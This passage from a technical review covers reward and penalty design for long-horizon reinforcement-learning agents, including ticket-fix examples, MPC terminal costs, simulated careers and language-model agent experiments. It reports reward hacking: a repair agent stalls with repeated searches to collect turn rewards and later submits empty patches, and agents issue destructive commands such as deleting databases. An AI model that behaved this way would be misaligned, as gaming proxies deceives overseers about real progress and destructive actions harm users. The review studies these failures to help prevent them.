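Let q be the share of tickets that get the thorough fix. The reopening rate is 0.1q + 0.6(1 − q), which is at most 0.20 when q is at least 0.8. Thorough fixes earn less reward than shallow ones, so the best policy uses as few as the limit allows. It gives 80% of tickets the thorough fix and 20% the shallow one, for an average reward of 0.76. Using only thorough fixes also meets the limit but earns 0.70, and using only shallow fixes exceeds the limit, with a reopening rate of 0.60.

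Training usually enforces a limit like this by adjusting λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured reopening rate − 0.20))

Here η is a small step size. When customers reopen more tickets than the limit allows, λ rises and the penalty gets heavier, and λ falls when they reopen fewer.

In this example λ settles around 0.6, where the two kinds of fix are equally good. Below 0.6, the agent prefers shallow fixes, the rate is 60%, and λ rises by 0.4η per update. Above 0.6, it prefers thorough fixes, the rate is 10%, and λ falls by 0.1η per update. If the policy responds at once to each change, λ rises four times as fast as it falls, so the agent spends four-fifths of training making thorough fixes. Averaged over training, this gives the right 80:20 mixture, but at any given moment the agent may be making only one kind of fix. A company that stopped training while λ was below 0.6 would then deploy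 an agent that made only shallow fixes. It could avoid this by saving policies from many steps and choosing among them at random, or by making the policy change more gradually than λ does.

The final λ also shows how quickly the best average reward rises as the limit is loosened. With a limit d between 10% and 60%, the best average reward is 0.64 + 0.6d, so allowing one more percentage point of reopened tickets would gain the company 0.006 per ticket. If that gain seems too small to justify the extra reopened tickets, the limit is too loose.

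These results hold only if the agent can mix its behaviour, some policy can meet the limit with room to spare, and the measurement is accurate. If half of the dissatisfied customers give up silently, λ adjusts by itself to the new threshold of 1.2, which a fixed weight would not do, but the limit now applies to a measured failure rate that is half the true one. The agent then needs to fix only 40% of tickets thoroughly to bring the measured rate down to 20%, while the true failure rate is 40%.

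A limit that is too strict causes a different failure. Suppose the company allows 5% and counts every ticket the agent receives, including those it ignores. The best policy is then to fix half of the tickets thoroughly and ignore the other half, with λ at 7. If the company counts only closed tickets, no mixture of fixes can meet the limit, and λ keeps growing as long as the agent closes anything.

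### Terminal costs

Engineers who control vehicles and robots face short horizons for a practical reason: planning far ahead takes too long to compute. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller uses a model of its surroundings to plan the next N steps, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. To avoid ignoring everything after step N, engineers add a terminal cost, which is an estimate of all the cost still to come from the place where the plan ends. Control engineers minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, so the signs are reversed. With ℓ for the cost of a step and V_f for the terminal cost, the controller minimises

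ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹ℓ_N₋₁ + γᴺV_f(x_N)

The ideal terminal cost is V*, the lowest long-run cost that any policy can achieve from each situation. By definition, V* satisfies

V*(x) = minimum over actions of [cost of this step + γV*(next situation)]

A controller that plans only one step ahead with V* as its terminal cost minimises exactly the expression in brackets, so it picks the action that is best in the long run. Substituting the equation into itself shows that the same holds for any number of steps N. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) state the conditions in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*: the plan, the terminal cost and V* must use the same discount factor, and no constraints may apply beyond the horizon.

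A correct terminal cost therefore doesn't change the best policy for the full task. It changes the best policy for a planner whose horizon is too short, so that the two policies match. Suppose each reopened ticket costs the company 1, some days later. A planner whose horizon ends when the ticket closes prefers the shallow fix. Once it subtracts the expected later cost, the shallow fix is worth 0.40 and the other fix 0.60, the same as under an additive penalty with λ = 1. The practical difference is that the planner uses a predicted cost, so it doesn't need to wait for customers to complain.

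V* can't be computed exactly for most real problems, so the quality of the estimate matters. In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate it and tested how much planning the controller still needed. The controller had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor so weak that this took several swings. The total cost was 4.57 when the controller planned one step ahead, 4.50 with ten steps and 4.41 with twenty. Planning further made up for some of the network's errors, but a single step was already within 4% of the twenty-step result. In another test, a point had to get around an obstacle to reach a target. It succeeded with the learned terminal cost, but without it the point got stuck in a corner of the obstacle, because every short plan that led out looked worse than staying.

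Hamze and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated truck in highway traffic, where the other drivers react to the truck's movements. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, used its value estimates as the terminal cost, and had the controller plan three steps ahead. This combination had no collisions and the lowest cost of any set-up they compared, including the learned agent alone and a controller with no terminal cost. Driving resembles most coupling problems more than a pendulum does, because the value estimates have to stay accurate when other people respond to the agent.

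Terminal costs, like penalties, need the right weight. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) bounds how much worse a controller can do than an existing policy that guides it. In the undiscounted case, the extra allowance in that bound disappears if the terminal weight is at least as large as the fastest rate at which the guiding policy's long-run cost changes between situations, which favours a large weight. However, *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* (2021) reports that while a suitable terminal cost makes stable control possible with a shorter horizon, one that is too large worsens the controller's actual performance. Some engineers had recommended large terminal costs for stability without analysing this effect.

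### Heuristic-guided learning

MPC requires a model of the environment, which many learning agents lack. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, bring the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The designer supplies a heuristic h(s), a guess at the best long-run return from each situation. A mixing coefficient m between 0 and 1 (the paper writes it as λ) sets how far the agent relies on the guess. The agent trains on a changed reward and a smaller discount factor:

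new reward = r + (1 − m)γh(s′)

new discount factor = mγ

At m = 1 this is the original problem. At m = 0 the agent acts greedily, and its only information about the future comes from h.

If the heuristic equals the optimal value function V*, the value of m doesn't change the best policy. The agent values an action at r + (1 − m)γV*(s′) + mγV*(s′), which simplifies to r + γV*(s′) for any m. Even a greedy agent (m = 0) would therefore behave as well as one that plans over the full horizon.

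The shaping terms cancel in the proof only if shaping and training use the same discount factor. If a designer shapes with γ but trains with the smaller mγ, (γ − mγ)Φ(s′) remains at each step, which is the reward that Cheng and colleagues add.

A wrong heuristic biases the result. Suppose h differs from V* by at most ε, ignoring any constant that applies to all situations. Then the loss from using it is at most

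(1 − mγ)² / (1 − γ)² × ε

With γ = 0.99 and m = 0.95, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17, and the bound is about 35ε. With m = 0, the bound is 10,000ε. These are worst cases, but they explain why the method raises m towards 1 during training. The agent uses the guess early, when it has little experience, and ends by optimising the original return.

A heuristic taken from a poor policy can still lead to the best one. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a row of ten positions in which the agent does best to walk right but has a small reward nearby on its left. They took one heuristic from an agent that moved at random and another from a short-sighted agent. The random agent earned less from the starting point, but its values rose and fell along the row in the same way as V*, and they led to the best policy even with m at 0.5 or lower. The short-sighted agent's values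 did not lead to the best policy at m = 0.5. Heuristics that are too low tend to do less harm than ones that are too high, because an agent will seek out situations where the heuristic is too high.

In tests on simulated robots, with 30 runs for each set-up, the heuristic-guided method usually learned faster than soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. On a reaching task that rewarded only arrival at the goal, plain SAC struggled and the heuristic-guided version reached the best performance much sooner. The gain was minor for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and on a swimming task the method may have settled on a worse solution. Cheng and colleagues also used the same heuristics for potential-based shaping in SAC, which did worse than SAC without shaping. They suggest that shaping changed the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and that SAC still planned over the full horizon.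 Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged therefore may not help the agent find it faster.

Raising m to 1 is safe only if the original reward includes the distant result. Suppose the ticket company leaves reopened tickets out of the reward and instead has the heuristic subtract 2 for each one. If γ is close to 1 and h is zero after the episode ends, the shallow fix is worth 1.0 − 1.2(1 − m) and the thorough fix 0.7 − 0.2(1 − m). The thorough fix is better until m reaches 0.7. Above that the shallow fix is better, so the company sees good behaviour early in training and short-term takeover later.

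### Reward Tweaking

Another approach, *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020), keeps the short horizon and learns a new reward to suit it. Designers usually judge agents by total reward but train them on discounted reward. In one of the paper's examples, going left earns 0.5 on each of two steps, while going right earns nothing on the first step and 2 on the second. Going right earns more in total (2 versus 1), but with discounting it is better only if 2γ exceeds 0.5 + 0.5γ, which means γ above 1/3. Every task of limited length has such a critical discount factor, and learning algorithms often become unstable before the discount factor gets that high.

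A replacement reward that solves the problem always exists if γ is above zero. Dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ cancels the discount, so the discounted sum of the new rewards equals the undiscounted sum of the old ones. The new reward has to depend on time, because the same event needs a larger reward if it happens later. A designer who raises λ to make up for a delayed penalty makes this correction by hand.

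This formula proves that a solution exists, but it would make a poor training reward because at γ = 0.98 it multiplies a reward at step 1,000 by about 600 million. Tessler and Mannor therefore train a network to produce a replacement reward while the agent learns. They compare stretches of past attempts and adjust the new rewards so that the stretch with the higher real total also has the higher discounted sum.

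With γ = 0, no replacement reward can put every set of attempts in the right order. For example, three attempts might start in the same place, with two going first to B and then ending with a reward of 2 or −1, and the third going straight to E for a reward of 1. The third should rank between the other two, but with γ = 0 only the first step counts, so the two that go through B get the same value. A suitable reward can still make a greedy agent take the best action at each step, but that reward has to include an estimate of long-run value, as it does in heuristic-guided learning.

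Tessler and Mannor first tested the method on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1, or −0.5 inside a puddle in the middle. The best route to the goal earns a total reward of −6.5. With γ below about 0.7, an ordinary agent stayed in the puddle and ended with a total of −11. Under the learned reward, even a greedy agent would have found the best route.

The harder test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that hops for up to 1,000 steps. Scores use the original reward without discounting and are averaged over five runs for each discount factor.

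| γ | Original reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 |

The learned reward helped most at γ = 0.97 and 0.98, where the effective horizon is 33 to 50 steps. At γ = 0.99, the gain was smaller than the spread between runs under the original reward. At γ = 1 it didn't help, which makes sense, because there was no discount to correct and the difficulty was unstable learning. The best overall result came at γ = 0.99, so an engineer who can train stably with a longer horizon should do that first and use the learned reward as a supplement. Learning the reward also requires considerable extra computation, but no extra interaction with the environment.

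Reward Tweaking can correct a specification failure caused by discounting, because the total reward still includes the later rewards that discounting shrinks. It can't add an outcome that the original reward leaves out. The replacement reward is trained to rank attempts by their original totals, so if those totals never include reopened tickets, it will rank the shallow fix first at every discount factor.

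### Comparison of the forms

In this table, "the best policy" means the best one for the designer's original return before any coupling.

| Form | Effect on the best policy | What the designer must know in advance | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive penalty | Replaces it once λ passes a threshold | A workable range for λ | Too small a λ leaves the greedy policy best; too large a λ makes doing nothing best |
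| Potential-based shaping | None, if the final potential is zero and the discount factors match | A score for every situation | A forgotten final potential changes the best policy unnoticed |
| Gate or product | Replaces it if success rates differ by a larger ratio than short-term rewards do | A reliable test or score for the long-run result | The agent earns almost nothing when success is rare |
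| Constraint with a learned multiplier | Replaces it with the best policy within the limit, often a mixture | A limit that some policy can meet | λ swings back and forth, or grows without end if the limit is impossible |
| Terminal cost | None for the full task; an exact estimate makes a short-horizon planner follow it | A model of the environment and an estimate of long-run cost | Too large a terminal cost worsens performance |
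| Heuristic-guided learning | None if h is exact or m reaches 1 | A heuristic that rises and falls with true long-run value | The agent seeks out situations that the heuristic overrates |
| Reward Tweaking | None for the total reward; corrects the effect of discounting | A total reward that already includes the distant result | Results vary widely between runs at short horizons |

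## Does subtracting a penalty stop a greedy policy?

A penalty above the threshold makes the greedy policy worse than the rival policy, but training still has to find the rival. Experiments with simulated careers, language model agents and robots suggest that whether it does depends mostly on what the penalty targets and when it starts.

### Simulated careers

Laying blocks is a bricklayer's best-paid task and the one that does the most damage to the knees. *Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) simulated a bricklayer's career from age 16 to 65. Each year, the agent divides its time among seven activities and decides how hard to work at each. It can't observe the damage to its knees, but it gets a signal resembling pain. This signal is of little use until damage passes 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is also when pay starts to fall.

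The simulated employer ends the career if block laying takes up less than 15% of the agent's time on average over five years. The agent can't observe this rule either.

Maass and Janzen first trained 20 agents with PPO and no discounting. These agents lasted until an average age of 27.8, and every test career ended because the agent broke an employer's rule that it couldn't see and hadn't learned. Their knees weren't worn out, since damage was only 0.16. They hadn't acted greedily either, since a greedy agent would have laid blocks all year and never broken the rule.

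For the next 20 agents, the simulation continued after they broke the rule, so that they could experience later years. Instead of losing the job, they lost 1 point of reward for each year in which they spent less than 15% of their time laying blocks. (A full year of block laying at maximum effort earns about 1 point.) Between attempts, they also practised in a copy of the simulator, a method called Dyna. In tests with the rule back in force, they lasted until age 24.7 on average, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.028). Half lost the job at 21, the earliest age at which the rule can apply. The other half lasted until between 26 and 38, which works out at an average of about 28.4, close to that of the first group.

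This comparison can't show which change did the harm, because the penalty, the longer careers and the extra practice were introduced together. No group got only the penalty or only the longer careers.

Giving up block laying altogether can't be the best response to the penalty, although Maass and Janzen argue that it is. Under their formula, an agent can avoid the charge of 1 by spending 15% of its year on block laying with almost no effort, which lowers its pay by at most about 0.12. The agents that gave up block laying therefore failed to learn the best policy. The shape of the penalty may have contributed. The charge is the same for a share of 14% as for a share of zero, although the paper calls the penalty linear, so an agent far below the limit gains nothing from a small increase. Maass and Janzen list a penalty that grows steeply near the limit as a priority for future experiments.

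Restricting the agents' choices kept them employed. When Maass and Janzen fixed the time shares and left only effort to learn, all ten agents reached 65. So did ten more that trained with the employer's rule active and without longer careers. This result follows almost directly from the design, because the fixed shares always met the 15% limit. Maass and Janzen took those shares from an optimal plan they had computed for the simulation, but a designer with a real task usually can't compute such a plan.

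### Full effort within 1% of training

The restricted agents kept their jobs, but most of them wore down their knees. Eight of ten learned nearly the same schedule, starting at maximum effort at age 16 and declining steadily to about a fifth of that by 60. They finished with a knee score of 0.52, where 1 is an undamaged knee. The reference policy keeps effort low throughout and finishes with 0.79. Maass and Janzen computed this policy by dynamic programming, which works backward from the last year to find the best choice in each situation.

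All eight agents reached maximum effort within the first 10,000 of a million training steps. Career length made no difference. Agents trained on careers of 13, 20 or 30 years settled on the same schedule and knee score in six to eight runs out of ten.

To explain this, Maass and Janzen analyse the first training update in a simpler model (their Proposition 1). The worker chooses between low effort e_L and high effort e_H each year. Effort e earns e^β(1 − D)² and adds κe to the damage, where D is the damage so far and β is at most 1. Before training, the policy chooses either effort with equal probability every year. The expected first update then shifts the policy towards whichever first-year choice gives the higher total reward.

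High effort immediately earns e_H^β − e_L^β more than low effort. The extra damage reduces pay in each of the H − 1 remaining years by at most 2κē(e_H − e_L), where ē is the average of e_L^β and e_H^β. The first update therefore favours high effort whenever

e_H^β − e_L^β > 2(H − 1)κē(e_H − e_L)

With values chosen to resemble the bricklayer's, the immediate gain is about 0.8 and the later loss is at most about 0.08 a year. The proof therefore covers careers of up to about ten years, shorter than any in the bricklayer experiments. Maass and Janzen acknowledge this limit and describe the condition as sufficient but not necessary. However, summing the model's exact losses instead of using the upper bound extends the limit only to about 15 years. For longer careers, the expected first update in this model favours low effort. The agents that trained on 20, 30 and 49 years committed to high effort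 anyway, so the model can't be the whole explanation. In the full simulation, damage below 0.3 doesn't reduce pay, which gives an untrained agent even less reason to limit its effort.

Maass and Janzen also tested whether a better starting point would help by setting the initial effort to about 0.2, close to the level in the reference policy. They decided in advance that their account would be confirmed if six or more of the ten agents escaped the usual schedule, and refuted if three or fewer did. Four escaped, compared with two in the original runs. But two of those four still reached maximum effort at age 16, and counted as escapes only because their later effort followed a different pattern. Only two agents kept their early effort low, the same number as before. Starting with low effort didn't protect the agents while the training signal still pushed them toward full effort.

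The knee score doesn't reliably measure how much reward the agents lost. One agent in the original runs finished with a better knee than the reference policy (0.83 against 0.79), and another did so in the second test, by working even less. Pay depends on this score only indirectly, through the rate at which damage builds up. The gap of 0.27 therefore shows that the agents wore out their knees, but not how much total pay they lost as a result.

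A second simulation, of a basketball player's 20 seasons, gave similar results. Agents with the penalty and longer careers left at 21.2, compared with 22.6 for those without (p = 0.003). Fixing the time shares again let all ten reach the end. Early commitment was weaker, with four agents in ten on the high-effort schedule. Both simulations use the same code and learning algorithm, so they don't show that other learners would behave this way.

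The penalty enforced the employer's rule, and no agent in either simulation was penalized for damage. Maass and Janzen didn't test whether a penalty for each year's damage would have stopped the early commitment to full effort.

### Penalties for specific actions

A penalty can work well when it applies immediately to an action that a program can recognise. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. A rule-checking program subtracted reward whenever the model issued a destructive command, such as deleting a database. The model still received the usual reward for finishing the task. Over five runs per design, the penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode.

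With the penalty, the model took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about 4 under the outcome reward alone, so it hadn't simply become passive. But it solved only 9.7% of the tasks with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the spread between runs. At such low success rates, the experiment can't show whether the penalty would hinder an agent that is good at the task.

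In simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, where the agents did succeed, Li and Shi penalised them for breaking rules, such as a requirement to read a file before changing it. Agents trained only on the outcome broke these rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high, for models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Li and Shi chose rules that don't affect whether the agent finishes the task. Their experiments therefore test how penalties change behaviour, but not whether a penalty can tie short-term reward to a distant result. The program also penalises the offending action immediately, so the experiments lack the delay that makes such a link difficult to create.

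The penalty-only experiment mentioned earlier is the most direct warning about coupling penalties. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With only a penalty for invalid steps, the model could avoid errors by attempting nothing, and all three runs collapsed. Li and Shi call this the "inaction trap". When they added credit for good steps, two runs still collapsed and the third reached full success. All three designs without a penalty kept working in every run.

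From these results, Li and Shi derive four rules:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, and never a mere lack of progress. If each unproductive step costs something, the cheapest policy is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act. The penalty should only influence how the agent gets there.
3. Reward the compliant action as well as penalising the violation. Without this credit, agents learned to comply more slowly and less reliably.
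4. Make sure that the agent sometimes complies early in training, and choose a target that is hard to game. Li and Shi use a few scripted demonstrations for the first part and reduce the penalties once the agent reliably complies.

The first rule needs care when the long-horizon proxy is a final result. In the ticket example, a heavy enough penalty for reopened tickets made it best to leave every ticket alone. A penalty for unresolved tickets would remove that incentive, because doing nothing would then be penalized too. This would also penalize a lack of progress, but at the end of the episode rather than at each step.

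Evidence for the fourth rule comes from a task in which the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but didn't save anything. The agent never tried the right sequence, so no reward scheme taught it that sequence. It learned the task perfectly from a single demonstration.

The other half of that rule, about gaming, matters for long-horizon proxies because they often rely on a model's judgement. In a customer-service task, Li and Shi replaced the rule-checking program with the agent's own model acting as a judge. The judge caught every violation, and about 6% of the violations it reported were false alarms. Agents trained on its verdicts averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task, while agents trained with the program averaged 0.38 violations and succeeded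 33% of the time. But each design had only three runs, and the reported spread in success is what one fully successful run and two complete failures would produce.

Penalties can also fail when they enforce the wrong rules. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as asking for confirmation before a risky step pushed the agent into inaction within a few training rounds. Li and Shi avoided this with rules drawn from the airline's own policy, but agents trained with those rules did no better on average than agents trained on the outcome alone. The remaining difficulty was working out what each customer wanted, which the rules didn't cover.

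Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents for phone calls and customer service, so he has a commercial interest in the method. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the two researchers' direction.

### Adding the penalty later

Robots can also get stuck doing nothing. If training penalizes large or jerky movements from the start, a robot can avoid the penalty by standing still, and it may never learn how to earn the task reward. One remedy is a reward curriculum, in which the agent first trains on the task reward alone and the designer adds the penalty later.

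Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, tested a penalty for large actions on 15 simulated control tasks. Their program added the penalty once the policy had adapted well enough to the task reward. For 14 of the tasks, the program added the heaviest penalty on average between 82,000 and 488,000 steps into a 2-million-step run, or 4% to 24% of the way through. In the remaining task, which was hard for the agents to learn, it added the penalty after about 1.2 million steps, and in half of the runs it never did.

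The curriculum helped most when the penalty was heavy and interfered with learning the task. In one task, a robotic finger has to spin an object. With the full penalty from the start, the agent mostly avoided large actions and never learned to spin the object, but with the curriculum it learned to spin it while avoiding large actions. When the task already required small actions, as in balancing a pole, the curriculum made little difference.

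A later version, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, phases the penalty in gradually. The reward is

(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

where the behaviour reward is mostly a set of penalties, and w rises from 0 to its final value over 200,000 steps. On four robot-arm tasks with a final w of 0.25, the success rate averaged 97.6%, compared with 62.1% when training used the full reward from the start. For a mobile robot, success rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. These results come from three runs per set-up.

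The exact timing mattered little if the first stage was long enough. Adding the penalty after 500,000 or 1 million of the 2 million steps gave similar results. Adding it after 250,000 steps was worse, though still better than having it from the start. Gradual changes did slightly better than sudden ones.

A curriculum can't make up for a badly chosen weight, because training ends with the same reward either way. When w was 0.75, success on the robot-arm tasks fell to nearly zero with and without the curriculum. At that weight, the task reward counts for a quarter of its original value, and avoiding movement may well have been the best policy. The mobile robot had a similar problem when Freitag and colleagues let w shrink its reward for reaching the goal, so they kept that reward at full size throughout training. This agrees with Li and Shi's second rule.

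The two versions differ on why the curriculum works. In the 2024 experiments, resetting the network at the switch made the final policy much worse, while deleting the stored experience had little effect. Freitag and colleagues concluded that the first stage helped mainly by training the network. In 2026, networks reset at the switch were unstable for a while but ended up performing about as well. The slower introduction of the penalty may have given them time to relearn the task, but the 2026 test used only two tasks and two runs.

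The 2024 paper reports that some policies that succeeded in the first stage got worse after the switch. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2025) added reward terms in three stages for simulated trucks and, according to both papers, found curricula largely ineffective.

### Keeping the short-term reward subordinate

A designer can also let the agent's results, rather than a curriculum's set order, determine how much each reward counts. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, NeurIPS 2024) presents such a method. The short-term reward is a heuristic, such as points for moving a robot's hand toward a door handle. The task reward measures the result, such as whether the door opened.

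Their method trains two policies at once. One learns from the heuristic alone. The other learns from

(1 + α) × task reward + heuristic reward

The multiplier α rises while the second policy does worse at the task than the first, heuristic-only policy. It falls while the second policy does better, but never below zero. It works like the learned multiplier in constrained training, except that the constraint's limit is the heuristic-only policy's current performance, which changes during training.

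Lee and colleagues compared seven designs on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches a policy trained only on the heuristic. The averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Task and heuristic, with adaptive α | 1.13 |
| Heuristic only | 0.98 |
| Task and heuristic, fixed weight | 0.84 |
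| Heuristic-guided learning | 0.70 |
| Task and heuristic, required to match a task-only policy | 0.27 |
| Task only | 0.17 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.02 |

The adaptive method beat the heuristic-only policy in 62% of comparisons. Adding the task reward with a fixed weight gave a lower average than leaving it out, so combining a short-term reward with the true objective doesn't guarantee a better result. As in Cheng and colleagues' tests, potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping, perhaps because of the choice of potential. Lee and colleagues scored each situation by the heuristic reward at that step, while a good potential would estimate all future reward.

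In another experiment, twelve graduate students quickly wrote heuristics for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The adaptive method did better than training on the heuristic alone for nine of them. For the other three, both methods scored zero. Two of those three heuristics had the wrong sign, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

Those failures show that the constraint is weak when the heuristic is poor. If the heuristic-only policy never opens the cabinet, a second policy that never opens it either still meets the limit, so α doesn't need to rise. The method protects the agent from doing worse than the heuristic alone, which is a weaker aim than preventing short-term reward from dominating the policy. It also needs the true task reward during training, so it can't help when the long-term outcome arrives after training ends. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their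 method isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy.

### Late penalties and early commitment

Most of the restricted bricklayers had committed to full effort by 1% of training. Freitag and colleagues usually added their penalty later, after 4% to 24% of training, and their robots still adapted. Late penalties can therefore work on at least some early habits.

The ticket example shows the effect of adding the penalty late. Suppose the agent starts with equal chances of making a shallow or a thorough fix and trains without a penalty for T steps, after which the company sets λ = 1. The shallow fix led by 0.30 before the switch, and the thorough fix leads by 0.20 afterward. Under simple gradient training with exact averages, where the policy changes at a speed proportional to the lead, it needs another 1.5T steps to return to equal chances. A delay of 1% of training therefore has little effect,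 but if the switch comes later than 40% of the way through, training ends with the agent still favouring shallow fixes. With λ = 2, the thorough fix leads by 0.70, and this cutoff moves to 70%.

In practice, training relies on sampled attempts, so a long delay can do more harm than this. If the chance of a thorough fix has fallen to 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain one. The other groups have no thorough fix to compare with the shallow ones, so raising λ doesn't help.

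The robots had an advantage over the bricklayers because their learning algorithms store past attempts and, after the switch, recalculate the rewards with the penalty included. The agent can therefore still learn from an attempt with gentle movements made much earlier in training. PPO, which trained the bricklayers, learns mainly from recent attempts. Once a policy has stopped trying low effort, those attempts provide little evidence that low effort would be better.

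The first stage also taught the robots to reach their goal, so in the second they only had to learn to do so more smoothly. The new penalty was easy to learn from because every large movement immediately reduced the reward. By contrast, a bricklayer trained first on pay alone learns to work at full effort, and would have to unlearn this once a penalty for damage was added.

Li and Shi instead apply penalties from the start, along with demonstrations of good behaviour, and reduce them once the agent complies. This suits rules that the agent can follow while learning the task, but penalties that would discourage it from trying the task at all are better introduced later.

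A penalty for knee damage might keep the agent from committing early to full effort, or it might discourage the agent from working. Researchers could test both possibilities by training the simulated bricklayers in separate runs that introduce the penalty at the first step, after 1% of training, or after 25%.

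## Does it help to pay short-term reward only when the long task succeeds?

Penalties can teach an agent to do nothing, as they did with Li and Shi's theorem prover. In the ticket example, a gate avoided this problem and still made the thorough fix the better choice. Sun and colleagues tested a gate on the software-repair agent described earlier.

### Gated Reward Accumulation

The agent was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 3,000 attempts by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and then ran GRPO for 100 steps on 457 repair tasks. In each attempt, the agent had 15 turns in which to run shell commands, view or edit files, search the web, and finally submit its changes as a patch. It could earn four rewards:

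- for the outcome, 10 if the patch passes the tests, 0 if it fails them, −1 if the patch is empty and −2 if the agent never submits;
- for format, 0.1 for each correctly formatted turn;
- for execution, 0.1 for each turn in which the tool runs without an error;
- for the choice of tool, 0.2 for each turn that uses the shell, the editor or the submit command, and 0.1 for a web search.

The gate removes all three turn rewards from an attempt if the outcome reward is below a threshold. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 0, so by their description the agent keeps its turn rewards if its patch fails the tests, but loses them if it submits an empty patch or nothing at all.

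They compared this with adding up the four rewards. Both versions of the model then attempted the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified. In this table, "completed" means the model submitted something, and "modified" means it changed the code before submitting. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Training steps | Added up: completed | Added up: modified | Gated: completed | Gated: modified |
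|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 19.6% | 47.6% | 19.6% |
| 25 | 19.4% | 6.6% | 67.0% | 23.8% |
| 50 | 12.4% | 4.6% | 79.0% | 22.2% |
| 75 | 9.0% | 4.0% | 93.8% | 22.4% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 80.6% | 17.2% |

Without the gate, the model earned short-term reward even when the long task failed. Short-term reward took over, so total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The model fell into an echo trap, repeating the same search command until it ran out of turns. In one attempt, it kept looking for a file even though the file's location was in the task description.

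### Why stalling paid

Sun and colleagues write that turn rewards accumulate over an attempt, but they don't give a formula for the total. A turn earns at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4, so 15 turns would earn at most 6.0 if the rewards were simply added without discounting. This arithmetic is not from their paper.

| Attempt | Turn rewards | Outcome reward | Total without gate | Total with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
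| 15 turns, never submits | 6.0 | −2 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Empty patch after 5 turns | 2.0 | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Failed patch after 5 turns | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Failed patch after 15 turns | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Working patch after 5 turns | 2.0 | 10 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Without the gate, which withholds short-term reward unless the long task succeeds, stalling for all 15 turns earns 4, twice as much as submitting a failed patch after five turns. Submitting a patch after five turns earns 2 + 10p on average, where p is the probability that the patch works. This beats stalling only if p is above 20%, but the model's success rate was 0.2%.

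Stalling still isn't the best policy, because a failed patch submitted on the last turn earns 6.0. But a failed patch earns less than stalling if the agent submits it before turn 10, and an empty patch earns less before turn 13. An agent that hasn't yet learned when to submit would often lose reward by submitting, so training probably made it less likely to submit at all.

Sun and colleagues compared the gate only with a penalty of 2, and a larger penalty might have worked as well. If the agent lost 6 for never submitting, stalling would earn 0, less than any failed patch with full turn rewards.

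The gate also leaves the agent with a reason to waste time, since a failed patch earns more after 15 turns than after five. *LexiHorizon* and *TRACE* both limit this incentive. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains agents to search for information and gives them a bonus for each search or other tool call. It multiplies the bonus by the reward for the answer, so a wrong answer earns no bonus, and caps it at 15% of the answer reward, which the agent reaches after 30 calls. *TRACE* (2026) rewards each turn for how much it raises the estimated likelihood of the correct answer. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so unnecessary turns add nothing to the total. The cancellation is exact only for the part of the reward that looks one step ahead. The full method also looks further ahead and adds some of the outcome reward, which spreads credit over more turns but makes the cancellation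 inexact.

### Submitting without solving

The gated model got much better at submitting, but at every checkpoint it solved only 0.2% of the software repair problems, the same as before reinforcement learning.

Most of the extra submissions were empty. At step 75, the model submitted in 93.8% of attempts but had changed the code in only 22.4%, so 71.4% of attempts ended with an empty patch, up from 28.0% before reinforcement learning. The share of attempts that changed the code rose by only 2.8 percentage points. The model could have learned to submit empty patches from the outcome reward even without turn rewards, because the penalty is 1 for an empty patch and 2 for a missing submission.

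By step 100, completion had dropped to 80.6% and modification to 17.2%, lower than at the start. Training ended there, so we don't know whether the decline would have continued. The gate prevented the collapse that plain addition caused, at least for 100 steps, but the results don't show that it helped the model pursue the real goal.

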